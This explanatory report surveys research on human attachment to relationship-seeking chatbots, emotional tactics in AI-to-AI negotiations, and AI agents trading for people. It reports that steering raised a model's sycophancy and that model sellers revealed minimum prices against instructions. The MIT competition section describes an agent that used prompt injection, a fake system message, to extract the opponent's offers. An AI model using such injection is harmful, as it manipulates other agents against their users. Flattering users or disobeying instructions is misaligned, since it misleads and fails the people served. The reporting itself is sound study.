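To find out what creates attachment, researchers need to vary a chatbot's behaviour over weeks while keeping everything else the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with a steering vector. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction:

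$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the steering vector and λ is the strength. Suppose the activation had only two numbers, (2, 1), and the vector were (0.4, −0.2). A strength of 0.5 would change the activation to (2.2, 0.9), and a strength of −1 would change it to (1.6, 1.2), pushing the behaviour the opposite way. A strength of 0 would leave the activation unchanged.

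The team trained the vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The relationship-seeking replies used humour, expressed simulated emotion, claimed lived experience and showed interest in getting closer to the user.

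A written instruction could have produced a similar style, but users can get a model to stop following its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on prompts shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

In the main trial, 1,996 UK adults talked to Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths from −1 to 1. They also randomised whether the conversations were about emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

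People with relationship-seeking models (strengths above 0) scored higher on several 0–100 scales than people with relationship-avoiding ones (strengths below 0):

- They felt more understood by the AI (10.3 points).
- They felt sadder when each week's conversations ended (6.0 points).
- They relied on the AI more, either by wishing they could consult it between sessions or by using its information and advice (2.7 points).
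- They felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts with it (2.5 points).

They also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, scoring 5.83 points higher than the other group at the end of the month, after adjusting for what people had intended at the start. In the single-session trial, the corresponding difference was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

### When wanting outlasts liking

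People rated the friendlier models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, while feelings of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern with the way people can go on wanting something, such as gambling, after they have come to like it less.

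They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose over the month while their liking fell. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of an avoiding one, about one more person fitted this pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, one more fitted it than among those who discussed policy with an avoiding model. But the classification depends only on the direction of the two trends, however slight, so it is at most an early sign, not a diagnosis of addiction.

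The behavioural results were less clear than the questionnaire results. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and 44% chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. People with avoiding models said goodbye about as often as people with seeking ones. Some of the goodbyes may have been politeness, as with Jessie, though people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session.

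Attachment, engagement and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a steering strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because effusive emotion and claims of lived experience seem false coming from a machine. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking. Scores were rising, and the median 2025 model scored the equivalent of a strength of 0.28. If the comparison holds, making a typical model somewhat friendlier would bring it closer to the level that produced the most attachment. The comparison is rough because another language model assigned the scores and only the steered Llama model went through the trial.

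The vector also affected sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of strengths, but some of the attachment may still have come from people hearing that they were right. A company that wanted a likeable chatbot without the flattery would need to know whether people were attached to the friendliness or the flattery.

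None of this improved wellbeing. The friendlier models lifted mood by about 2.5 points just after a conversation, but the lift shrank over the month. By the end, emotional health was the same with seeking and avoiding models, and the estimate ruled out a difference larger than about 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

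### Relief from loneliness and the risk of dependence

Most participants in that trial had not sought out a companion, and lonely people might gain more. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) supports this. Users described feeling less lonely in their app reviews, and in an experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. De Freitas also sees risks, and told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that chatbots aimed at the loneliest groups, older people and young men, would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

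Longer trials show smaller benefits and little sign of addiction. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of Flourish, people who used the app reported more resilience but no less depression, anxiety or stress. Most had no clinical problem at the start, which left little room for improvement. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against companion apps being addictive for everyone, though people who choose a companion may form stronger habits than people assigned one.

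Studies that follow users for a year give more cause for concern, though they can't establish causation. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. Increased use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, but only on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. The broader measure is more stable, so the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

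A companion chatbot could do harm by taking the place of other people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented or fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The estimated effect by this route is tiny, with one standard deviation more chatbot use linked to about 0.02 standard deviations lower wellbeing. The second survey also measured current use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from company first and then talked to chatbots more.

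Experiments offer some support for this explanation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. One of them compared people who repeatedly received advice from a flattering, neutral or challenging AI with people who used no AI. In the five-day DeepMind study, people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. The third group, whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire, did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this chatbot seemed more like a machine and so was a less natural substitute for a person.

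People with few friends may face the greatest risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit posts by companion users with those of similar people and found that users expressed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, though interviewed users valued the emotional support. The study matched people on their past posts, but some may still have turned to a companion because a crisis had begun.

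Together, these studies suggest that short-term relief is likely but a lasting benefit is doubtful. They also give good reason to watch for dependence among isolated people. The randomised trials are too short and too broad to measure that risk well, and the year-long surveys can't separate it from the loneliness that led people to the apps.

### Whether attachment changes decisions

People follow advice from chatbots they have no attachment to. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. A control group had talked about hobbies and picked up suggestions along the way, and 59.5% said they had followed them. Even when following the advice would be hard to reverse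 or have serious consequences, more than 60% said they had followed it. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers. Still, when a devoted user follows a companion chatbot's advice, the attachment may have had little influence on that decision.

The best evidence that a closer relationship adds to a chatbot's influence is the difference in reliance in Kirk and colleagues' trial, because it assigned people to the friendlier models at random. But the difference was only 2.7 points, and the measure combines using the AI's information or advice with merely wanting to talk to it between sessions. In the DeepMind study, people who felt closer to the chatbot over time also became readier to take its advice, but they came to see it as more competent too, which could explain their readiness just as well.

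In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), each extra point of closeness people felt to a chatbot was associated with a €1.00 larger donation. The increase was similar for trust (€0.97) and perceived competence (€0.92), so closeness doesn't stand out. The link between closeness and donations may also arise because generous people feel closer to a chatbot that collects for charity.

None of these studies recorded whether attached users buy more subscriptions or more of the products a companion recommends. The farewell experiments show that pressure can get users to send more messages and stay for another minute or so, but it is an inference that this increases revenue. Romance fraud suggests that affection can lead people to give money, but its victims believe that a person loves them.

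Kirk and colleagues have collected data that could help show whether a growing relationship increases a chatbot's influence. Once a week, their participants talked with the AI about a moral dilemma and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The team plans to report the results separately. If, after several weeks, people with a friendlier model gave more than people with a less friendly one, and the gap was wider than in the first week, that would be the first good evidence that it does. The researchers would still have to show that the cause was attachment rather than the flattery that came with it.

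## What warmth and anger do in negotiations run by AI

When AI agents bargain with each other, warm agents tend to do better than hostile ones, mostly because they reach more deals. Anger can make the other side lower its price, but that doesn't help if the talks then collapse. Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models bargaining with each other, and some of it probably doesn't apply to people.

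### Emotion as a signal

Negotiators keep their limits secret, so each side looks for clues to what the other will accept. If the woman with the broken boiler reacts angrily to a price of £2,300, the firm may conclude that she is near her limit and about to leave. If she sounds delighted, it may conclude that she would have paid more. *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) applies a psychological framework based on this idea, "emotions as social information", to AI agents. The framework makes sense for language models because it holds that emotions influence other people mainly through observable behaviour.

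The same emotional signal can help or hurt a negotiator, depending on the situation. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) summarises several studies of human negotiators. Sinaceur and Tiedens found that anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives, presumably because anyone with a better option could leave. Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson found that displays of positive emotion helped negotiators close deals and gain concessions. Jeong and colleagues, however, found that a warm manner led to worse economic results when the two sides were only dividing a fixed amount. Negotiators who began positive and then turned negative won larger concessions than those who were negative throughout.

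### When a better price is not worth the risk

Suppose a buyer uses an angry agent in some negotiations and a warm agent in others. The angry agent closes 40% of its deals and gains £30 on each. The warm agent closes 90% and gains £20 on each. If a failed negotiation earns nothing, the averages per negotiation are:

- Angry agent: 0.4 × £30 = £12
- Warm agent: 0.9 × £20 = £18

The angry agent does better than the warm one when only completed deals are counted, but it would have to reach a deal in 60% of its negotiations to match the warm agent overall.

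The comparison also depends on what the buyer can do if the negotiation fails. If another seller offers a gain of £*v*, the averages become 12 + 0.6*v* and 18 + 0.1*v*, which are equal when *v* is £12. Above that, the buyer gains more on average from the angry agent, because a failed negotiation costs little. A seller with no other customers is less likely to walk out, which would raise the angry agent's success rate above 40%.

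### The MIT competition

The largest test of warmth in AI bargaining is a competition that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held online in February 2025. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes how entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for an AI agent and tested them in practice negotiations over a used lamp. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their instructions.

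In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for example once as landlord and once as tenant, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. The contracts covered several issues, so the two sides could increase their joint gain by trading concessions, as the heating firm and its customer could by adding a service plan.

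The organisers recorded whether the agents reached a deal, how much value each agent claimed and, for the contracts, how much value the pair created together. They also asked each agent to rate the negotiation on a questionnaire designed for people, which covers fairness, the relationship and satisfaction with the result.

The organisers had GPT-4.5 read each entrant's instructions and score them from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Dominance means being firm and pressing one's own interests. It is separate from coldness, so an agent can score high on both warmth and dominance. One of the organisers also scored a fifth of the instructions, and these scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 would be perfect). The scores measure what the entrants asked for, which is not always how their agents behaved.

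MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two negotiating agents. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well on deals, value and the other side's satisfaction.

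### Where the advantage of warmth came from

Warmer agents reached more deals in all four negotiations. They also claimed more value on average, but this pattern changes if the analysis excludes failed negotiations. The next table, calculated from the organisers' estimates, shows how the value an agent claimed changed with each extra 50 points of warmth or dominance. A failed negotiation counted as zero for the furniture and 500 points for the contracts.

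| Negotiation and average value claimed | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table (37 dollars) | +6 | −6 | −1* | +0.5* |
| Used chair (28 dollars) | +3 | −1* | +3 | +4 |
| Employment contract (1,634 points) | +112 | −33 | +26* | +28 |
| Rental contract (1,900 points) | +226 | −90 | −17* | +10* |

\* Could be due to chance.

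Warm agents came out ahead because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. The deals they reached had somewhat worse terms in three of the four negotiations, as in the example of the £20 and £30 gains. Warm agents may have closed difficult deals that colder agents lost, and difficult deals tend to have poor terms, so the worse terms do not prove that warm agents gave too much away.

Warm agents also created more joint value across all the contract negotiations, but among completed contracts there was no detectable link between warmth and value created. Warmth therefore seems to have kept the talks going without making the agents better at finding profitable trades. The other side's satisfaction also depended mostly on whether there was a deal. Completed deals received an average rating of about 5.7, and 50 extra points of warmth raised that by at most 0.02.

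Dominance was clearly linked to claiming more value in negotiations over the chair, and in employment negotiations that ended in a deal. For the table and the rental contract, the link could be due to chance, so the organisers' description of dominant agents as especially effective at claiming value holds for only some of the negotiations.

All of these results are correlations, because the entrants decided how warm to make their agents. Every agent faced the same opponents, so easier opponents cannot explain the differences. But entrants who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. The instructions for "Therapist 2.0", for example, also included an order to extract value. Warmth and dominance together accounted for only about 1% or less of the variation in value claimed across negotiations.

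The organisers' analysis of the transcripts also leaves cause and effect unclear. Agents that expressed thanks, wrote positively and asked questions reached more deals, while long conversations more often ended without one. But agents may express more thanks because talks are already going well, and a conversation may run long because the two sides are far apart.

Many entrants expected toughness to win. Among the 157 who competed in both rounds, agents became less warm and more dominant on average after the entrants saw their preliminary results.

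Two of the most successful agents used techniques that have little to do with emotion. The overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote a private analysis before it bargained, covering its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it should walk away. "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a language model in ordinary text. According to MIT Sloan, it sent the other agent what looked like a system message that asked for three offers, from opening bid to best and final, and promised to keep the answers hidden. This made it one of the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction.

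### Assigning the emotion directly

Luca and colleagues avoided the problem of self-chosen instructions by assigning an emotion to each side. A buyer and a seller bargained over 350 real products, from groceries to real estate. Each had instructions to show anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness, or had no emotional instructions. The team tested all 36 combinations with five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and always used the same model for both sides. Any consistent difference between an angry buyer and a happy one therefore came from the instructions.

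The table shows the results for buyers. Discounts are relative to the retail price. The last column is the product of the first two figures, which gives a rough average over all negotiations, including those that failed.

| Buyer's emotion | Talks that ended in a deal | Discount in completed deals | Discount averaged over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
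| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fearful buyers got the best prices when they bought, but they bought so rarely that happy buyers did almost five times as well overall. The seller's emotion affected the deal rate less than the buyer's did, with rates ranging from 6% for angry sellers to 18% for surprised ones.

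Sellers lowered their prices about three times as fast per round for angry buyers as for happy ones, but the angry buyers gained nothing from these concessions. They rarely accepted an offer, and about 87% of their negotiations ended in rejection. Their talks lasted six rounds on average, compared with nearly 14 for happy buyers, and the few deals they made brought no discount.

Anger is a useful signal in human bargaining because it changes what the other side does, while the angry person can still accept a good offer. Here the sellers responded to the anger as the theory predicts, but the instruction to be angry also seems to have changed the buyer's own decisions. A buyer that wrote angry messages but judged each offer calmly might have got a deal at a low price. Luca and colleagues did not test this, because the same instructions shaped both the buyer's tone and its choices.

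The instructions also included some bargaining strategy. For example, the anger instruction told the agent to respond firmly, and the happiness instruction told it to keep a cooperative tone. But deal rates were consistent with these results when the prompt named only the emotion.

The deal rates are low partly because, in half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's wholesale cost, so no price could satisfy both. If every agent had kept to its limits, the deal rate could not have exceeded 50%, and the happy buyers' 28.9% would mean that they closed about 58% of the feasible deals. But the deal rate also counts purchases that exceeded the budget, so some of the happy buyers' extra deals may be ones they should have refused.

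### Changing emotion during the talks

An agent with a fixed emotion cannot start out friendly and turn stern, or calm down once the price has fallen. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, looked for sequences of emotions that help a buyer. Their method is an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many candidates, keeps the successful ones and makes new candidates by combining and altering them. Each candidate is a policy, meaning a set of rules for moving from one emotion to the next. The method works as follows:

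1. Each policy starts with several random sequences drawn from seven basic emotions, for example neutral, angry, neutral, happy.
2. The program turns these sequences into a table of transition probabilities. If anger appears 10 times and a neutral state follows it 6 times, the estimated chance of going from angry to neutral is about 60%. The program also adds a small count to every possible transition so that rare ones are not ruled out. With an added count of 1 for each of the seven emotions, the estimate becomes (6 + 1) / (10 + 7), or 41%.
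3. The buyer starts out neutral. Before each message, the program draws the next emotion from the table and adds a line such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt. The seller receives no emotional instructions.
4. A third model decides whether the two sides have agreed, broken off or should continue.
5. When the talks end, the policy receives a reward based on the buyer's savings and the number of rounds.
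6. Policies with higher rewards are more likely to become parents of the next generation, and the very best survive unchanged.
7. Parents exchange parts of their sequences, and the program occasionally replaces an emotion with a random one. It then combines the new transition probabilities with the old ones.
8. The cycle repeats until the rewards stop improving or the program reaches a set number of generations.

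Apart from a constant, the reward for a successful negotiation is:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{savings}}{1 + \log(\text{rounds})}$$

Savings run from 0 to 1. With natural logarithms, savings of 0.2 give a reward of 0.077 after five rounds and 0.061 after ten, so the same savings give a smaller reward when a deal takes longer. A failed negotiation gets no reward. A policy that uses so much anger that sellers leave will therefore tend to disappear, even if its rare deals are excellent.

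Long and colleagues tested the evolved policies on 20 sales of items such as electronics, furniture and vehicles, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 as buyers and sellers in all nine pairings. Buyers with evolved policies reached more deals, saved more and finished faster than buyers with no emotional instructions or with one fixed emotion.

It's not clear how much of this improvement comes from emotion. The evolved policies had been selected for good results over many rounds, while the buyers in the comparison had not. A fairer test would put the same effort into evolving sequences of plain tactics, such as "hold firm" or "offer a little more". If those did equally well, the emotions would only be another way of telling the buyer when to be tough.

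The method also uses little emotional intelligence in the usual sense. Long and colleagues include the price history in their definition of the buyer's state, but during the talks the program draws each emotion based on the previous one. The buyer can turn angry right after a generous offer, because the draw does not depend on the seller's last message. A human negotiator who did that would seem erratic, and the other person might well stop treating the anger as information.

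### Bargaining against people

Vaccaro and Curhan, who also worked on the MIT competition, propose a method called personality engineering that could address the competition's main weakness. Researchers would set an agent's warmth and dominance at chosen levels, such as 50 out of 100 for each, and check with questionnaires or human raters that the agent behaves as intended. They could then change one trait while keeping everything else the same, and test combinations that people find hard to sustain, such as being very warm and very firm with a hostile opponent. The paper reports no new experiment. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may change behaviour less than raising it from 70 to 80, and that the same settings may produce different behaviour in different models.

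Researchers could also use the method to test the same agent against people and against other AIs. Vaccaro and Curhan call the existing evidence on this comparison mixed. They suggest running thousands of negotiations between AI agents to identify promising personalities, then smaller experiments with people to correct the estimates.

The link between warmth and reaching a deal seems the most likely to hold for people, because it agrees with some older research. Kopelman and colleagues found that positive emotion helped human negotiators close deals. Warm agents also accepted worse terms, which is similar to Jeong and colleagues' finding that warmth can hurt in price bargaining.

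Warmth may help less in negotiations between people, however. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models and found that people adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models tended to fix on extreme positions within the bargaining range. In the MIT competition, between 25% and 37% of negotiations ended without a deal, depending on the task. If rigid bargaining caused many of those failures, people would fail less often, and warmth would have fewer failures to prevent.

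People and models also differ in how they respond to bargaining power. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* aimed for the same points regardless of their leverage, whereas Sinaceur and Tiedens found that people's response to anger depended on their alternatives. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may stay even if treated badly. Both claims depend on leverage, so negotiations between agents that ignore it are a poor way to test them.

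The 0.4% deal rate shows how language models act when told to be angry, so it isn't a reason to expect angry people to reject almost every deal. The sellers' faster concessions are more relevant to a company that wants its agent to pressure customers, but those sellers were also language models, and a person can dismiss a machine's anger as a trick.

The satisfaction scores need similar caution because AI agents supplied them. To check how well AI can judge satisfaction, the organisers had an AI agent read transcripts of negotiations involving people and guess how each person had rated the experience. Across 228 ratings, the guesses correlated with the real answers at 0.58 and so accounted for about a third of the variation. This is enough to detect a general pattern, but not to predict how a particular customer will feel.

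A person may also remember how an agent behaved. Every negotiation in the MIT competition was a single encounter, so an agent that treated its opponent badly faced no consequences later. Vaccaro and Curhan note that among people, satisfaction with one negotiation predicts better economic results in the next, although it can also produce a pride that harms later performance. A heating firm with an angry agent may lose not only today's deal but also the chance to sell the same customer a service plan next year.

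## Who gains when AI agents bargain for people

People whose AI agents run on stronger models tend to get better prices than people whose agents run on weaker ones. In a trial with real goods, the people who got worse prices didn't appear to notice. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively helps much less than upgrading its model, though telling it how long it can wait may matter a great deal. Nobody has settled what such an agent owes its user or the other side, or who must honour a bad deal.

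### A market in which only the agents haggled

The agents in the MIT competition bargained over imaginary furniture, but those in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what manner. Each employee's answers became the instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend. For a week in December 2025, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

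Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants took a survey before learning which run was real and how the runs differed. They then exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

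Opus got better terms than Haiku for the people it represented. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Across all 782 deals in the four runs, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

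The price estimates are less certain than the number of deals, because Opus was assigned at random but the deals were not. Opus may have found keener buyers rather than bargained harder with the same ones. The owner would get the money either way, but part of the advantage would then have come from finding better buyers.

Aggressive instructions had no clear effect. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also set their asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid no less than other buyers. The agents could follow unusual instructions. When one owner asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, his agent pleaded for a bicycle, saying its boots had holes in them.

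### Why people may not notice that they lost

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but that difference could be due to chance.

One reason is that a poor deal can still be a gain. If the owner of the bicycle would have accepted $25, selling it for $38 leaves her $13 better off than keeping it. She can't tell from the deal that the buyer would have paid $65. She would see the loss only if she knew the buyer's limit or watched a better agent sell the same bicycle.

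Participants saw the results of all four runs, which no ordinary customer could, but comparing them was still hard. In the real run, each person took part in about five deals on average. At roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would cost its owner about $13 in total, which is easy to miss when the runs also differ in which items sold. Averaging the fairness ratings may hide more of the loss. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, deals in which Haiku sold too cheaply would cancel out deals in which it paid too much.

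Some people may have noticed the disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. That split could easily occur by chance, but a test with 28 people would detect a real 61% preference for the Opus results only about one time in six. The survey shows that the disadvantage was not obvious, but it doesn't rule out that people could perceive it.

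### Ruthless and cooperative book traders

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was a market without money. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. According to Realtid's Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön*, 201 people took part. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also see that everyone got a book they liked.

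Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Realtid reports that ruthless instructions raised an agent's score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku to Opus raised it six times as much, or about 0.12.

To check how well the agents knew their owners, Anthropic asked participants to rank ten books and compared each ranking with the agent's. The two agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, and guessing would get about half right, so the chat added about five correct pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about their owners rather than to how they traded. An owner might therefore do better to spend another five minutes describing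 her tastes than to tell the agent to be ruthless.

Both experiments took place among colleagues with little at stake. Among strangers, a ruthless agent might gain more, or it might lose more deals, as the colder agents in the MIT competition did.

### How people and models bargain

An agent can also bargain worse than its owner would. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three, and language models then played from the same starting positions. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. People received as a bonus whatever value they gained by trading.

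In the three-colour version of the game, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible joint gain and language models achieved 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair, but other people often refused them. The models, mainly GPT-4o, made generous proposals that other copies usually accepted. A program written for the game achieved the most, up to 80%, by proposing selfish trades, even though many were refused.

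Similar total gains can be divided very differently. Say Ann values blue chips at $0.20, Ben values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If Ann swaps one blue chip for one green, she gains $0.30 and Ben gains $0.40. If she offers two blue chips for one green, she gains $0.10 and he gains $1.30. The second trade doubles the joint gain and Ben will gladly accept it, but Ann gets only a fourteenth of that gain. When generous models trade with each other, their concessions can balance out. Against a selfish opponent, the generous agent's owner would end up with less. Qian and colleagues did not test this, because people played only with people and models only with models.

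*LLM Rationalis?* shows more clearly who loses. A buyer and a seller bargained over a house listed at $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. When people bargained, the median price was $230,000, halfway between the two limits. With GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the median was $225,000, so the buyer got all of the $10,000 between the limits and the seller gained nothing.

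The sellers contributed to this by revealing the lowest price they would accept. Three of the four models often did so early in the conversation, against their instructions. Once a buyer knows that the seller will accept $225,000, the buyer has no reason to offer much more. A sale at $230,000 would have given the seller $5,000 more than that minimum, and revealing the minimum puts all of that gain at risk.

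The model buyers tended to open at $225,000, the seller's limit. *LLM Rationalis?* treats this as a failure to assert value, which seems odd when the buyers did so well. Opening there can cost a buyer money, though, if the seller bargains back. Suppose the seller opens at $235,000 and the two meet halfway between their first offers:

- A buyer who opens at $225,000 pays $230,000.
- A buyer who opens at $220,000 pays $227,500.

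A buyer who opens at the lowest price the seller would accept loses some gain with every concession. Opening lower leaves room to raise the offer without that loss, because the seller would have refused the lower offers anyway, but a very low opening may end the talks. In the study, these openings cost the buyers little because the sellers gave way.

People also paid more attention to the other side. Active listening and empathetic questions were the main strategy in 30% of the human negotiations and in fewer than 5% of those between models. A model that rarely listens may miss profitable trades. But the paper's claim that better models don't bargain better is based on only four small models, the newest from 2025, and later work with a wider range of models contradicts it.

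### Patience as a setting

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over how many units of a product to supply and the total payment, but only the buyer knew how well the product would sell. Both agents' instructions also gave each side's patience as a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain loses a tenth of its value for every round of delay.

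The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 why patience pays in a simpler game, where two sides take turns to propose a division. Take the £600 joint gain from the boiler, and let the customer's agent make the first offer. Its best offer leaves the firm with exactly what the firm could get by refusing and making its own best offer a round later. The firm's best offer follows the same rule. Together the two conditions give:

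$$\text{customer's share} = \frac{1-\delta_{\text{firm}}}{1-\delta_{\text{customer}}\,\delta_{\text{firm}}}$$

Here δ is each side's discount factor. If both are 0.8, the customer gets 0.2 / 0.36, or 56% of the gain, which is £333. If her agent bargains with a factor of 0.9, she gets 0.2 / 0.28, or 71%, which is £429. Changing that one number in the agent's instructions gets her an extra £95, provided the firm believes the agent is using the higher factor.

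In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the patience settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gain. That share depends on which settings the researchers chose and on both agents knowing them. In an ordinary negotiation, the other side would have to judge from the agent's behaviour whether it could wait.

People who bargain for themselves can usually be only as patient as their circumstances allow, but they can tell an AI agent to bargain more patiently. For example, a customer with no heating in January can tell her agent to bargain as if she could wait until March. The risk is that the agent will actually make her wait. The agents in the study took almost three rounds on average to agree, compared with the 1.25 that theory predicts. Under the study's assumptions, this delay reduced the possible gain by between 21% and 34%. Software can complete three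 rounds in seconds, so the real loss could be far smaller, unless a person has to approve each round.

The study also qualifies the lesson of *Project Deal*. Within one company's range, the stronger model did get more. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% of the gain and a GPT-5-mini buyer took 35.2%. Between companies, capability was a poor predictor of a model's share. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% as a seller against other companies' top models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. Each company's models seem to bargain in their own way, so someone who pays for the most expensive agent could still get a soft negotiator.

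Capability mattered more for avoiding outright mistakes. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest in none. A simple program could check every contract for a loss before the agent signs, but it would not stop the agent from accepting a small profit when a large one was available.

### What an agent owes its user and the other side

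In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. One of the questions is how often an agent should ask its user for guidance. The report, relayed in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, relies on two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment.

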